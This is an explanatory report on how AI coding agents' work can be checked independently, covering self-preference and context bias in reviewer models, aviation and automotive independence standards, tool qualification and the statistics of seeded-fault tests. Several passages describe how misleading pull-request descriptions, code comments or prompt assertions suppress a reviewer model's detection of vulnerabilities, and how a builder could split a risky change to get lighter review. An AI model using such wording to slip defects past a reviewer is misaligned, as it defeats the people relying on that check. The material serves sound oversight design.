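Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed its average rating by no more than about half a point out of ten. The bias depended on whether the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and it was much weaker when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch there. A company that tests its reviewer on code written by others may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will check code it wrote itself. The tasks were short, however, and the effect may differ after a coding agent has worked for hours in one session.

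*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 Python functions, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under different conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a first review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. Only the difference between the new-session review and the second review was statistically significant.

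In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a new session also beat a single review in the original session. Song withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results, so they might not have come from the model. The remaining records also lack the raw output, and the paper is a single-author preprint, so even the revised figures need some caution. Planted errors are also a poor test of the third premise. They did not come from the model misreading the task, so the original session contained no misreading for the reviewer to inherit.

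### A different model

One common reason for using a different model is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to score its own work more highly than it deserves. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten recent models scored their own answers and those of others, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for factors such as answer quality. Before those controls, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher on average, GPT-5.5 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51. Two models, including Grok 4.3, scored their own answers significantly lower than those of others, and the remaining five showed no significant difference.

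A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with an extra control. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how strongly the judge still favoured it. Then they replaced the judge's own answer with an equally bad one from a third model and measured again. A judge that favours the third model's answer just as strongly is poor at judging the question, rather than biased towards its own answers.

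On one set of open-ended questions, for example, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the four experiments, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. The judges were mostly older models, and some still showed the bias, but self-preference is a weaker reason to use a second model than the earlier research suggested.

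A different model might still notice different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to three models from other companies. When every reviewer saw only the finished work, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%, against 28.6% for the original model in a new session. None of these differences was significant. The original model scored higher than all the others on code and lower on tutorials, though Song did not test those gaps for significance.

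The second model looked more useful when Song combined two reviews. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model (p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from mixing models. This pairing was also among the best Song could have formed from the data. The section on design diversity covers the separate question of how often different models miss the same defect.

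Other models also raised their own type of false alarm, claiming that a tool or feature in the work did not exist, possibly because it was missing from their training data. By a rough keyword count, these claims made up about 7% of their false reports.

A team paying for one review would do best to choose the model that catches the most planted faults in the team's own code, whoever makes it. If the team pays for a second review, using another capable model is probably a better use of the money than asking the builder to recheck its work in the same session.

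### The author's description

A reviewer agent with a fresh context and a different model usually still reads what the author wrote about the change. It may also see who the author is and whether earlier checks passed. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details affect a search for security vulnerabilities by giving eight models the same code and changing only the surrounding text.

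One test attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, the instructions stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability. In a third, an earlier automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ code flagged when the accompanying text was alarming minus the percentage flagged when it was reassuring. A negative number means the model flagged less when the text was alarming.

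| Model | Author | Stated consequences | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 (not significant) | +14 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |

The effect of the earlier result matters most for code review, because pipelines often give the reviewer a report that all tests have passed. If the builder wrote those tests, the reviewer may check less carefully because of the builder's own opinion. Sonnet 4.6 was much more affected than GPT-5.2, which judged code somewhat more harshly when an earlier analysis had called it safe.

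These models were poor at detecting vulnerabilities. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the author, only 49% to 55% of the C and C++ samples that the models flagged were vulnerable. Random flagging would have achieved about 50%, because half of the samples were vulnerable. The text mostly changed how readily the models flagged code, and hardly improved their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

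*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift when the prompt asserted that a file was free of a particular kind of vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of vulnerable files under neutral wording but only 3.6% with the assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 97.4% to 75.5%, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 dropped less, from 95.7% to 88.8%. The high starting figures are misleading, because under neutral wording these models also flagged most files that developers had already repaired.

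Neither of these tests used an author's own description of a change, but a later experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues did, using real review tools and misleading pull requests. Removing the description, commit message and code comments restored detection wherever they had suppressed it.

The evidence that an author's words influence a reviewing model is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a 100-sample experiment by Thornton, too small to be conclusive, in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. It also cites a study in which separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. Because a warning in the prompt may not be enough, a pipeline should withhold the author's account during the first reading.

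### What a reviewer loses

Some of the withheld context is useful. Suppose the payment builder deletes each retry key after 24 hours because the company said in a chat thread that its app never retries later than that. A reviewer that hasn't seen the thread may report the deletion as a defect, and a builder that accepts the report may then undo a deliberate choice. The company can avoid this by putting such decisions in the specification, where the reviewer can read them without seeing the rest of the builder's reasoning.

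Withholding the request as well would be a mistake, because someone who sees only the payment code cannot know that the company wanted one charge per order across all sessions. When Song withheld the request from the three outside models, the strongest model's score barely changed and the other two rose by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points, although the 3.0-point gain shrank to 0.9 when failed sessions counted as zero. Song did not test these changes for significance, and many of the planted errors, such as a tutorial that contradicted itself, were visible without the request.

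Sion and April's two-step review controls when the reviewer sees the code. In the first step, the reviewer has the specification and the names it needs to call the program, and writes tests for what the program should do. The pipeline then freezes those tests so that seeing the builder's solution cannot lead the reviewer to weaken them. In the second step, the reviewer reads the code and may add tests for risks it finds there.

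When the same model carried out both steps, most of the benefit came from the first, before the reviewer had seen any code. The tests from that step caught 27 faults that the second step missed, the second caught 7 that the first missed, and both caught 186, counting each fault once per run.

The first step also exposed gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents and payments service. The same-model reviewer that used both steps asked in all five runs whether an empty retry key was valid. The reviewer that had the code from the start never asked, perhaps because it had already seen an answer in the code. But withholding the code does not guarantee good questions, because GPT-5.5 also began without it and never raised the point.

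Neither a fresh context nor a different model tells the reviewer why the builder chose a particular design. UT Austin's course presentation *Models should verify each other* suggests a way to introduce those reasons later. The reviewer first examines the change and the surrounding code, with read-only access and without seeing the builder's diagnosis. The builder must then answer every numbered finding, and may reject one if it cites evidence. In the presentation's example, the reviewer reports a missing test, the builder names an existing test that fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks this in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, any serious disagreement goes to a person.

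This is teaching material without measurements, but it fits the experiments well. The reviewer forms its own view before it sees the builder's reasons, then treats them as claims to check. If the two agents disagree about whether a payment after a new login counts as a retry, neither can settle it from the code, but the company can answer in a sentence.

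## Independence graded by the harm a failure could cause

A second reviewer takes time and money, so several safety standards require more independence where a failure could do more harm. The best-known example in civil aviation is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), following DO-178C is one acceptable way to show that aircraft software meets the European Union's safety rules.

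### Software levels in DO-178C

A separate safety assessment first identifies what would happen to the aircraft if the software behaved wrongly. The worst outcome determines the software level, from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly with serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
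| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the manufacturer must demonstrate, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the levels differ in which objectives apply and which need independence, but the objectives themselves stay the same. For example, teams at Levels B and C both compare the code with its detailed requirements, but only Level B requires someone other than the programmer to do it.

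The system depends on assigning the right level. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument implicit in DO-178C and finds that it relies heavily on the separate safety assessment. If the assessors give Level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, the developers can follow every rule for that level and still be more likely to miss a critical error. Assigning too strict a level wastes money.

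There is also little published reasoning behind the exact boundaries. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and agreed even less on why each belonged at a particular level. The levels therefore reflect experts' experience and negotiation, not measurements of how many errors an independent check prevents.

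### Why the published counts differ

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives that need independence for Levels A to D, each three more than in the table above. Both sets of counts should come from Annex A of the standard. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the annex's ten tables by name.

The Level B total of 18 objectives that need independence is the easiest to reconstruct. Holloway and Graydon list ten verification objectives and another three concerning how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The other five are quality-assurance objectives, which concern whether the team followed its plans and standards. At Level C, only these five need independence, and at Level D only two of them apply.

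The extra three probably come from the last table in Annex A, which covers communication with the certification authority. Its three objectives are the same at every level from A to D. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* lists the Annex A tables with objectives that require independence, and this table is not among them, so the lower counts are more likely to be correct.

The reconstruction also shows that programmers may verify their own code at Level C, provided that someone independent checks that the team followed its process. An independent check of the code itself is required only from Level B upwards.

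### Someone other than the developer

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer performs it, and a tool may provide the equivalent of the human check. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that the team corrects problems. Rapita Systems claims that the standard defines independence only as requiring a different individual, but Pothon notes that DO-178C restates the glossary definition in its section on verification.

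The definition applies to one item at a time. Two programmers on the same team can check each other's code, as long as neither checks their own. If a tool takes the place of one of them, the team may first have to show that it can rely on the tool, a process called tool qualification.

A companion document, DO-248C, explains why this is enough. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, DO-248C says independence is meant to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A colleague at the next desk can do that, so DO-248C does not call for a separate company or reporting line. A separate reporting line would protect against pressure, which the definition addresses only through the authority of quality assurance.

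DO-248C applies the same reasoning to tests. Aircraft developers divide requirements into high-level ones, which say what the software must do, and low-level ones, which are detailed enough to code from. In the payment example, a high-level requirement is that a retried payment never charges the customer twice, and a low-level one is that the server builds the retry key from the order number and the user ID. A programmer who thinks the key needs the session ID instead will probably use the session ID in the test too, so the test will pass. Where the standard calls for independence, the person who wrote the code is therefore not allowed to write the tests for the low-level requirements.

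The author may still write the tests for high-level requirements, because teams usually develop those requirements more collaboratively. People who discuss a requirement together are presumably more likely to catch a misunderstanding. This reason doesn't apply when a single agent turns a one-line request into requirements, code and tests, so a company that borrows the rule for agents should apply it to both kinds of test.

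### The ladders in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

Two other standards call for more organisational distance between checker and author as the risk rises. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. The table shows what each step adds.

| Checker | What the step adds | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
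|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | A reading by someone who did not produce the work | Required for the marked verification objectives | Independent person | I0 if the check is only recommended, I1 if it is compulsory |
| Someone with another line manager | Freedom from pressure by the author's immediate superior | Not required | No separate step | I2 |
| Someone outside the author's department | Protection from the department's managers and deadlines | Not required | Independent department | I3, which also requires separate resources and authority over release |
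| Someone outside the organisation | Protection from the interests of the developer's organisation | Not required | Independent organisation | Not required |

These ladders apply to somewhat different work. DO-178C requires independence for individual verification tasks, such as comparing code with requirements. IEC 61508 applies its ladder to the functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge whether the system has achieved the safety it needs. ISO 26262 applies its ladder to reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work, which it calls "confirmation measures".

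IEC 61508 grades safety functions from 1 to 4. It allows an independent person to assess a function at grade 1 but requires an independent organisation at grade 4. At grades 2 and 3, the choice of assessor depends partly on whether the design is complex, the technology is new and the developers have built something similar before. By that reasoning, a company that has just started using coding agents should choose a more independent checker than a company with years of results from them.

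ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the vehicle. For the functional safety assessment, the standard calls for I2 independence at grade C and I3 at grade D.

The first step toward independence provides most of the protection against a misreading, while later steps mainly protect the reviewer from pressure. A company therefore has to decide which of these risks it is paying to reduce before it makes the reviewer more independent.

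### The payment change and a change to help text

These safety scales do not apply directly to a double charge, because it does not endanger an aircraft. A company needs its own scale, perhaps based on how many customers a failure would affect, how much money they could lose and how easily the company could put things right. Suppose the company treats payments as strictly as aviation treats Level B, and the builder agent makes its usual mistake of tying the retry key to the login session.

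At Level D, the payment code would need tests based on the high-level requirement, including tests of abnormal conditions. An expired session could be one such condition, but the builder may write the tests itself and has not considered that case. Level C adds a check that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. This check could expose the error, because "one charge per order and session" does not comply with "never charges the customer twice". But the builder may perform this check too, and it will probably miss the conflict because it assumes all retries happen within one session. Level B requires someone other than the builder to perform the check.

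Level B also has stricter rules on test coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercise, but they would not help here. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests run every line. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that the tests also produce every possible outcome of each decision. The relevant decision is whether the server has already stored the retry key. The first payment gives "no" and a retry in the same session gives "yes", so the builder's tests fully cover that decision and miss the double charge. Level A adds a rule for decisions that combine several conditions, but this one has only one. In this example, the benefit of moving from C to B therefore comes from having a different reader.

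The second change replaces "log in" with "sign in" on a help page. The next table gives one reasonable way to divide the checks.

| Check | Retry key | Help text |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request clear and complete? | An agent that has not seen the code lists open questions, and the head of payments answers them | The person who asked for the change reads the new wording |
| Do the detailed requirements match the request? | A payments engineer who did not direct the builder | Not needed |
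| Does the code match the requirements? | A reviewer agent with a fresh context, then the payments engineer | A tool confirms that only the text changed |
| Does the result work? | An agent that has not seen the code writes the tests, and a script compares charges with the bank's test records | Spelling and link checkers |
| Are important cases missing from the tests? | A coverage tool finds code that never ran, and the payments engineer looks for missing situations | Not needed |
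| Did the required checks take place? | Someone with authority to stop the release | The merge gate checks automatically |

Some changes to help text need more than this. A sentence telling customers that they can safely log back in and press "pay" again could cause thousands of them to trigger the double charge. A rule that puts all documentation in the low-risk group, as Vercel's broadly does, could miss this risk. The company should grade the sentence by what customers may do after reading it.

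### When both roles are instances of one model

It is unclear whether a second instance of the builder's model counts as "someone other than the developer". Read literally, the phrase excludes it, because "someone" means a person. A reviewer agent could still qualify as a tool, but only if the company can show that it is equivalent to the human check. Identifying the developer can be just as hard. If an engineer gives an agent a task and the agent writes the code, both have shaped the result, so neither should count as the independent reviewer. Stripe avoids this problem by having a second engineer review the change after the engineer who set the task has reviewed it.

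The purpose given in DO-248C suggests a better test, which is whether one misinterpretation could affect both the code and the check. If the reviewer reads the builder's explanation, it clearly could. If the reviewer starts with a fresh context, the answer is less certain. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh instance of the builder's model sometimes caught session faults that the builder's own tests always missed. But the builder in that experiment had not misread the specification, so the result does not show how often a new instance would avoid a misreading that the model tends to make.

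A defender of same-model review could object that the standard is easy for people to meet. Two programmers who studied at the same university and have shared an office for ten years still count as independent. Nobody has to prove that they think differently, so it may seem unfair to require that proof of an agent.

The standard could rely on two people always differing in some of their experience. Two instances of one model, however, have the same training and differ only in the text they receive and some randomness in their answers. If the model tends to assume that a retry happens within one session, every instance will share that tendency. A different reviewer name, which is an easy and fairly reliable sign of a different reading among people, is therefore very weak evidence of one among agents.

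A second instance should therefore not satisfy an independence requirement by itself when the main danger is that the request was misread. It becomes more useful once a person has settled what the request means. If the head of payments has written that a retry after a new login is still the same payment, checking the code against that sentence leaves much less room for interpretation. The second instance can then do most of the detailed checking, while a person remains responsible for the meaning of the request.

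The company also needs a record of the separation. LDRA advises manufacturers to provide evidence that the reviewer took no part in development. For an agent, the record should include the model and version, its instructions, the files it read and who started it. Otherwise, a pipeline could list a "developer" and a "verifier" that differ only in name.

### When a small edit has distant effects

All of this assumes a company can grade a change before reviewing it, which may be difficult when an agent's small edit alters behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an agent shortens login sessions from one day to 15 minutes by changing one number in a settings file. It does not touch the payment code, but many more customers now have to log in again before they retry a payment. A fault that used to double-charge a few customers a month could now affect hundreds. A rule based on the size of the edit or the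 purpose of the file might let this change through with little review.

The best approach is to grade a change by the parts of the system it can affect. EASA advises manufacturers that modify previously approved software to carry out a change impact analysis, which identifies the effects of the change and the verification it needs. This analysis should cover the requirements, design and code that the change affects, even if nobody edited them, as well as configuration data such as the session setting. The change to the session length would then receive the same grade as the payment code that depends on it. Grading by effect also prevents a builder from getting a lighter review by splitting a risky change into several small ones.

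With partitioning, not every change needs the strictest review. Partitioning separates parts of the software so that a fault in one cannot interfere with another. Even at Level D, DO-178C requires evidence that this separation works. If the help pages run as a separate service with no access to payment code or data, a company can give them a low grade without predicting every mistake an agent might make there. The company cannot give the login system a low grade on the same basis while the retry key depends on the session ID.

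An impact analysis may still miss a connection. For example, a tool could find that the payment code reads the session ID but not that the length of the session matters. DO-178C's rule on "derived requirements" is useful for decisions of this kind. Developers must tell the people responsible for the safety assessment about requirements they have added themselves, which may go beyond the original system requirements. Holloway and Graydon explain that those people can then change the system requirements or the software level.

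"One charge per order and session" is a derived requirement in this sense. If the builder had reported it to the person who grades risk, that person could have corrected it, or at least recorded that payments depended on the session. But a builder that has misunderstood the request may not notice that it has added anything. A reviewer agent should therefore compare the request with the finished code and make its own list of decisions the builder added.

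Holloway and Graydon themselves question whether risk assessment can remain separate from software development as software takes on more functions and its parts become more connected. The problem is greater with agents, which can change many connected parts in a day. A change should receive the higher grade when the impact analysis cannot rule out an effect on payments.

A company can also measure how often its grading fails by giving the full review to a random sample of the changes it graded low-risk. If it examines 300 and finds that none deserved a higher grade, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in about 95% of such samples (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That may be good enough for a small team, but at 1,300 low-risk changes a week, a 1% error rate would still let through 13 that needed a stricter review.

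## Qualifying a tool before relying on its verdict

DO-178C may require *tool qualification* before a tool replaces an independent human check. This qualification covers only one stated use of the tool. The same tool may therefore need no qualification at a company where an engineer repeats its work, but a good deal of evidence at a company where nobody does.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether it could insert an error into the software or fail to detect one, and whether anything else would catch that error. A reviewer agent that only reports defects cannot insert an error into the payment code, but it can miss the retry key that contains the login session. This does no harm if a payments engineer still reads the change as carefully as she would have without the agent and notices the problem. If she skips the change because the agent found nothing, the error goes uncaught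 and some customers will pay twice.

### The three criteria in DO-178C

Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft software, such as a program that generates source code from a diagram, because they could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers tools that cannot insert an error but can fail to detect one, such as a program that checks source code against the team's coding standard. The manufacturer relies on such a tool only for that check.

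Criterion 2 also covers tools that can fail to detect an error, but it applies only when the manufacturer uses the tool's result to justify dropping or reducing another step. For example, a tool might analyse a program and report that none of its calculations can produce a number too large to store. Criterion 3 applies if the manufacturer relies on the tool only for that analysis, but criterion 2 applies if it also uses the report to justify skipping the tests that feed very large numbers into the program.

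Pothon explains the difference by comparing verification to a series of filters. When a tool's result justifies dropping another check, one filter disappears, so the tool must be more reliable to compensate. The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, had a single category for both cases.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The levels below match those EASA gives for converting older tool qualifications to DO-178C.

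| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces another step | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that can insert errors face much stricter demands than tools that can only fail to detect them, presumably because a failure to detect does harm only if someone has already made an error. This is less reassuring when a builder agent produces hundreds of changes a day than when a disciplined team wrote the code, since each fault is another one the reviewer could miss.

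### What DO-330 requires

DO-330 sets out what a manufacturer must show at each of the five levels. RTCA published it alongside DO-178C in 2011 as a separate document, partly so that makers of tools for cars, spacecraft or medical devices could use it too. Under DO-178B, a tool that could insert errors had to meet the same objectives as the aircraft software itself. According to Pothon, this did not always make sense. For instance, a tool running out of memory on an engineer's computer does not have the same consequences as flight software running out of memory in the air.

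At TQL-5, the manufacturer can treat the tool more or less as a closed box. It writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it under normal operating conditions. At TQL-4, the manufacturer also needs requirements that describe everything the tool can do, some detail of the tool's internal design, and evidence that the tool meets those requirements.

A reviewer agent might meet TQL-5 if its task is narrow enough. A company can test whether the agent reports every retry key that omits the user ID, but nobody can demonstrate that it "finds all defects". TQL-4 is a poor fit for a language model because the model's developers never listed its functions; they trained it and then measured what it could do.

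Pothon writes that if a tool falls short of TQL-4, the manufacturer may qualify it at TQL-5 and rely on it only for the check it performs, without using the result to drop anything else. For a reviewer agent, this would mean accepting its verdict on retry keys while keeping every other check on the payment code.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result by combining two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). *Tool impact* is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if the manufacturer has high confidence that something will prevent the malfunction or detect its effects, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

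| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

ISO 26262 numbers its tool confidence levels (TCLs) in the opposite direction from DO-330's levels, so a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification and one at TCL3 needs the most. The evidence can come from earlier use of the tool, an evaluation of its development process, tests of the tool itself, or its development under a safety standard. For the most dangerous hazards, ISO 26262 gives more weight to tests and to development under a safety standard than to past use.

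The error detection rating depends on how well later checks catch the tool's errors. In the payment example, the builder wrote the tests and assumed that every retry happens within one session, so the tests cannot catch this fault. The reviewer agent should therefore be rated TD3 for this fault, even if a company claims TD1 on the grounds that the tests will catch anything the agent overlooks.

### Three uses of one reviewer agent

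The same agent can need very different amounts of evidence depending on what people do with its output. The table below assumes the company treats its payment code as strictly as Level B software.

| What the agent does | If it overlooks the fault | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds comments to a full human review | The engineer may still find it | No qualification | TCL1 |
| Decides which changes a human reads | Nobody reads the change if the agent calls it low-risk | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on later tests |
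| Approves changes alone | The change merges | Criterion 2, TQL-4, if the approval replaces more than the agent's own check | Usually TCL3 |

An agent that only comments needs no qualification as long as the engineer still does a full review, because the company relies on that review. If engineers begin to skim whatever the agent has passed, they are relying on its verdict, whatever the written procedure requires. Vercel found that people had approved many pull requests within minutes, which suggests that this could happen easily. A company can check for it by occasionally withholding the agent's comments and comparing how many planted faults engineers find with and without them.

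When the agent decides which changes a human reads, the important mistake is calling a risky change low-risk. The company needs evidence about that mistake. Good comments on the changes people do read can't provide it, because they give no information about the changes nobody read.

An agent that approves changes alone has to replace everything the reviewing engineer contributed. She may have compared the code with the original request, noticed a missing test and remembered last year's billing incident. If the evidence for the agent covers only the comparison of code with requirements, the company has dropped the other checks.

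Some invented figures show how much the burden can grow. Suppose that, among 100 faulty changes, the engineer misses 40 and the agent misses 10. If their misses are independent, four faulty changes get past both. Without the engineer, ten get through. To match the earlier result on its own, the agent would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to 4%, and the company would have to show that it had done so. If the two tend to miss the same faults, more than four were already getting past both, so the agent's miss rate would not have to fall as far.

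An agent that repairs what it reviews, as Claude Ship's agents can, writes part of the product. Unless someone else verifies the repair, the agent meets criterion 1, which means TQL-2 at Level B. A builder agent meets criterion 1 for the same reason, but companies avoid having to qualify it by checking everything it writes. If the only checker is a reviewer agent, only the evidence for the reviewer can justify leaving the builder unqualified.

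### What 300 seeded faults can show

Suppose the company plants 300 faults in otherwise correct payment changes, and the reviewer agent catches them all. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. By the same arithmetic as for the sample of 300 low-risk changes, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

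A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The reviewer would have to catch about 3,000 faults without a miss to lower the bound to 0.1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many faults the builder produces. If 130 of the 1,300 changes in a week are faulty, a reviewer that misses 1% of them lets through about one faulty change a week. That may be tolerable on a help page but probably not in payments.

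The company also has to test the agent on correct changes, because an agent that rejects everything will never miss a fault. These changes should resemble ordinary work and include some that look suspicious but are correct, such as a deliberate 24-hour limit on stored retry keys.

### How the 1% bound can fail

The calculation assumes that the 300 faults are a fair sample of those the builder will make. Seeded faults are often small edits, such as a reversed comparison, because these are easier to produce than realistic misunderstandings of the request. Suppose 5% of the builder's real faults involve login sessions and the reviewer misses 40% of those, the rate at which Sion and April's same-model reviewer missed their two session faults. Its overall miss rate is then at least 2% (0.05 × 0.4), but it could still catch every fault in a test set without session faults, which would give a bound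 of 1%.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. If a script made the 300 faults from ten patterns, and the reviewer always catches either every version of a pattern or none, the company has effectively run ten trials. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

The company's own record of bugs is a better source of faults. Someone can put an old bug back into the current code and pair it with the request the programmer was working from. This still leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. Faults from public projects carry a further risk, because the model may have seen both the bug and its repair during training.

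Repeated tuning on the same faults is harder to spot. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the reviewer's instructions, each of which misses 1.5% of faults. Any one version has about a 1% chance of a perfect score on 300 faults, but if the results are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. The engineers will choose that version and report a bound of 1%. The problem is worse if they add hints after each miss, such as "check whether the key contains a session ID", because the instructions gradually become a list of answers. Once the instructions are final, the company should test them on new faults and use those faults only once.

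*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can reward the wrong thing. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO developed a coding assistant for automotive software. They gave the models a set of coding and architecture rules, then used pattern-matching programs to count violations of the same rules in the generated code. By this measure, the generated C code was better than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. The researchers concluded that the result reflected what the checkers rewarded rather than better code. The checkers also left out every rule that requires an understanding of what the code does, so the researchers recommend established automotive checking tools for production use.

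A reviewer agent may also give different answers about the same code. In the workshop presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, points out that this fits poorly with qualification processes, which expect predictable tools. He also doubts whether a manufacturer can estimate how often such a tool will raise false alarms or miss errors.

The 1% bound can still be valid when a reviewer's results vary between runs, because a test can estimate the average miss rate as long as the company tests the reviewer the way it will use it. If production uses one run, the test should score single runs. If testers instead run the agent five times on each fault and count the fault as caught when any run finds it, the estimated miss rate will be too low. A fault that the agent catches in 60% of runs would count as caught 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), but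 a single production review would miss it 40% of the time.

Finally, the tool itself may change. When a manufacturer modifies a qualified tool or the environment in which it runs, EASA expects a change impact analysis, as it does for modified aircraft software. A language model's vendor can update the model under the same product name without the customer noticing. The 300 results then come from a different reviewer than the one in use. Changing the agent's instructions or how the files it reads are chosen has the same effect.

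The company should therefore stay on one exact model version where the vendor permits it. It can also insert 30 new faults into the reviewer's work each week. If an update raised the miss rate to 10%, the chance of at least one miss among the 30 would be about 96%. A reviewer with a miss rate of 1% would still miss at least one fault in about a quarter of the weeks, so a single miss is a reason to repeat the full test before rejecting the new version.

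### How accurate the measured reviewers were

Several of the 2026 experiments described earlier tested reviewers on code or other work whose defects the researchers already knew. The results differ widely, partly because the researchers established the true defects in different ways.

| Experiment | Source of the known defects | Defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sion and April | Faults seeded in three small services | 95.4% on average for the best reviewer | That reviewer's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, after rescoring |
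| Song | Five errors planted in each piece of work | F1 score of 28.6% in a new session | Included in the F1 score |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerable files, compared with files that developers had repaired | 95.7% to 97.4% with neutral wording | Most repaired files |
| Shahriar and colleagues | A set of code samples, half of them vulnerable | Varied with the accompanying text | 45% to 51% of flagged C and C++ samples |

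The high figure for Sion and April's reviewer comes from favourable conditions. It had a detailed specification and could run its own tests on a small program, whereas Song's reviewer had to find errors by reading. A company whose requests are one line in a chat thread should expect worse than 95%.

None of these reviewers comes close to having few enough misses and false alarms to approve changes alone. False alarms are also a greater burden in ordinary work than in a test set where half the code is faulty. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer that flags 95% of the faulty changes and half the correct ones produces 95 justified alarms and 450 false ones. About five in six alarms would be false, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

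Consistency depended on the fault. Sion and April's same-model reviewers gave identical results on equipment loans in every run, but caught the session faults only some of the time. An average over all faults would overstate the reviewers' consistency on session faults, the kind that charge a customer twice.

Researchers who seed faults know exactly which defects they added, but not whether they chose the right kinds. Test sets built from real vulnerabilities are more realistic, but their labels are less certain. A repaired file may still contain a defect that nobody has found, so some alarms counted as false may be correct. In a qualification test, a person should therefore read at least a sample of the alarms on supposedly correct code.

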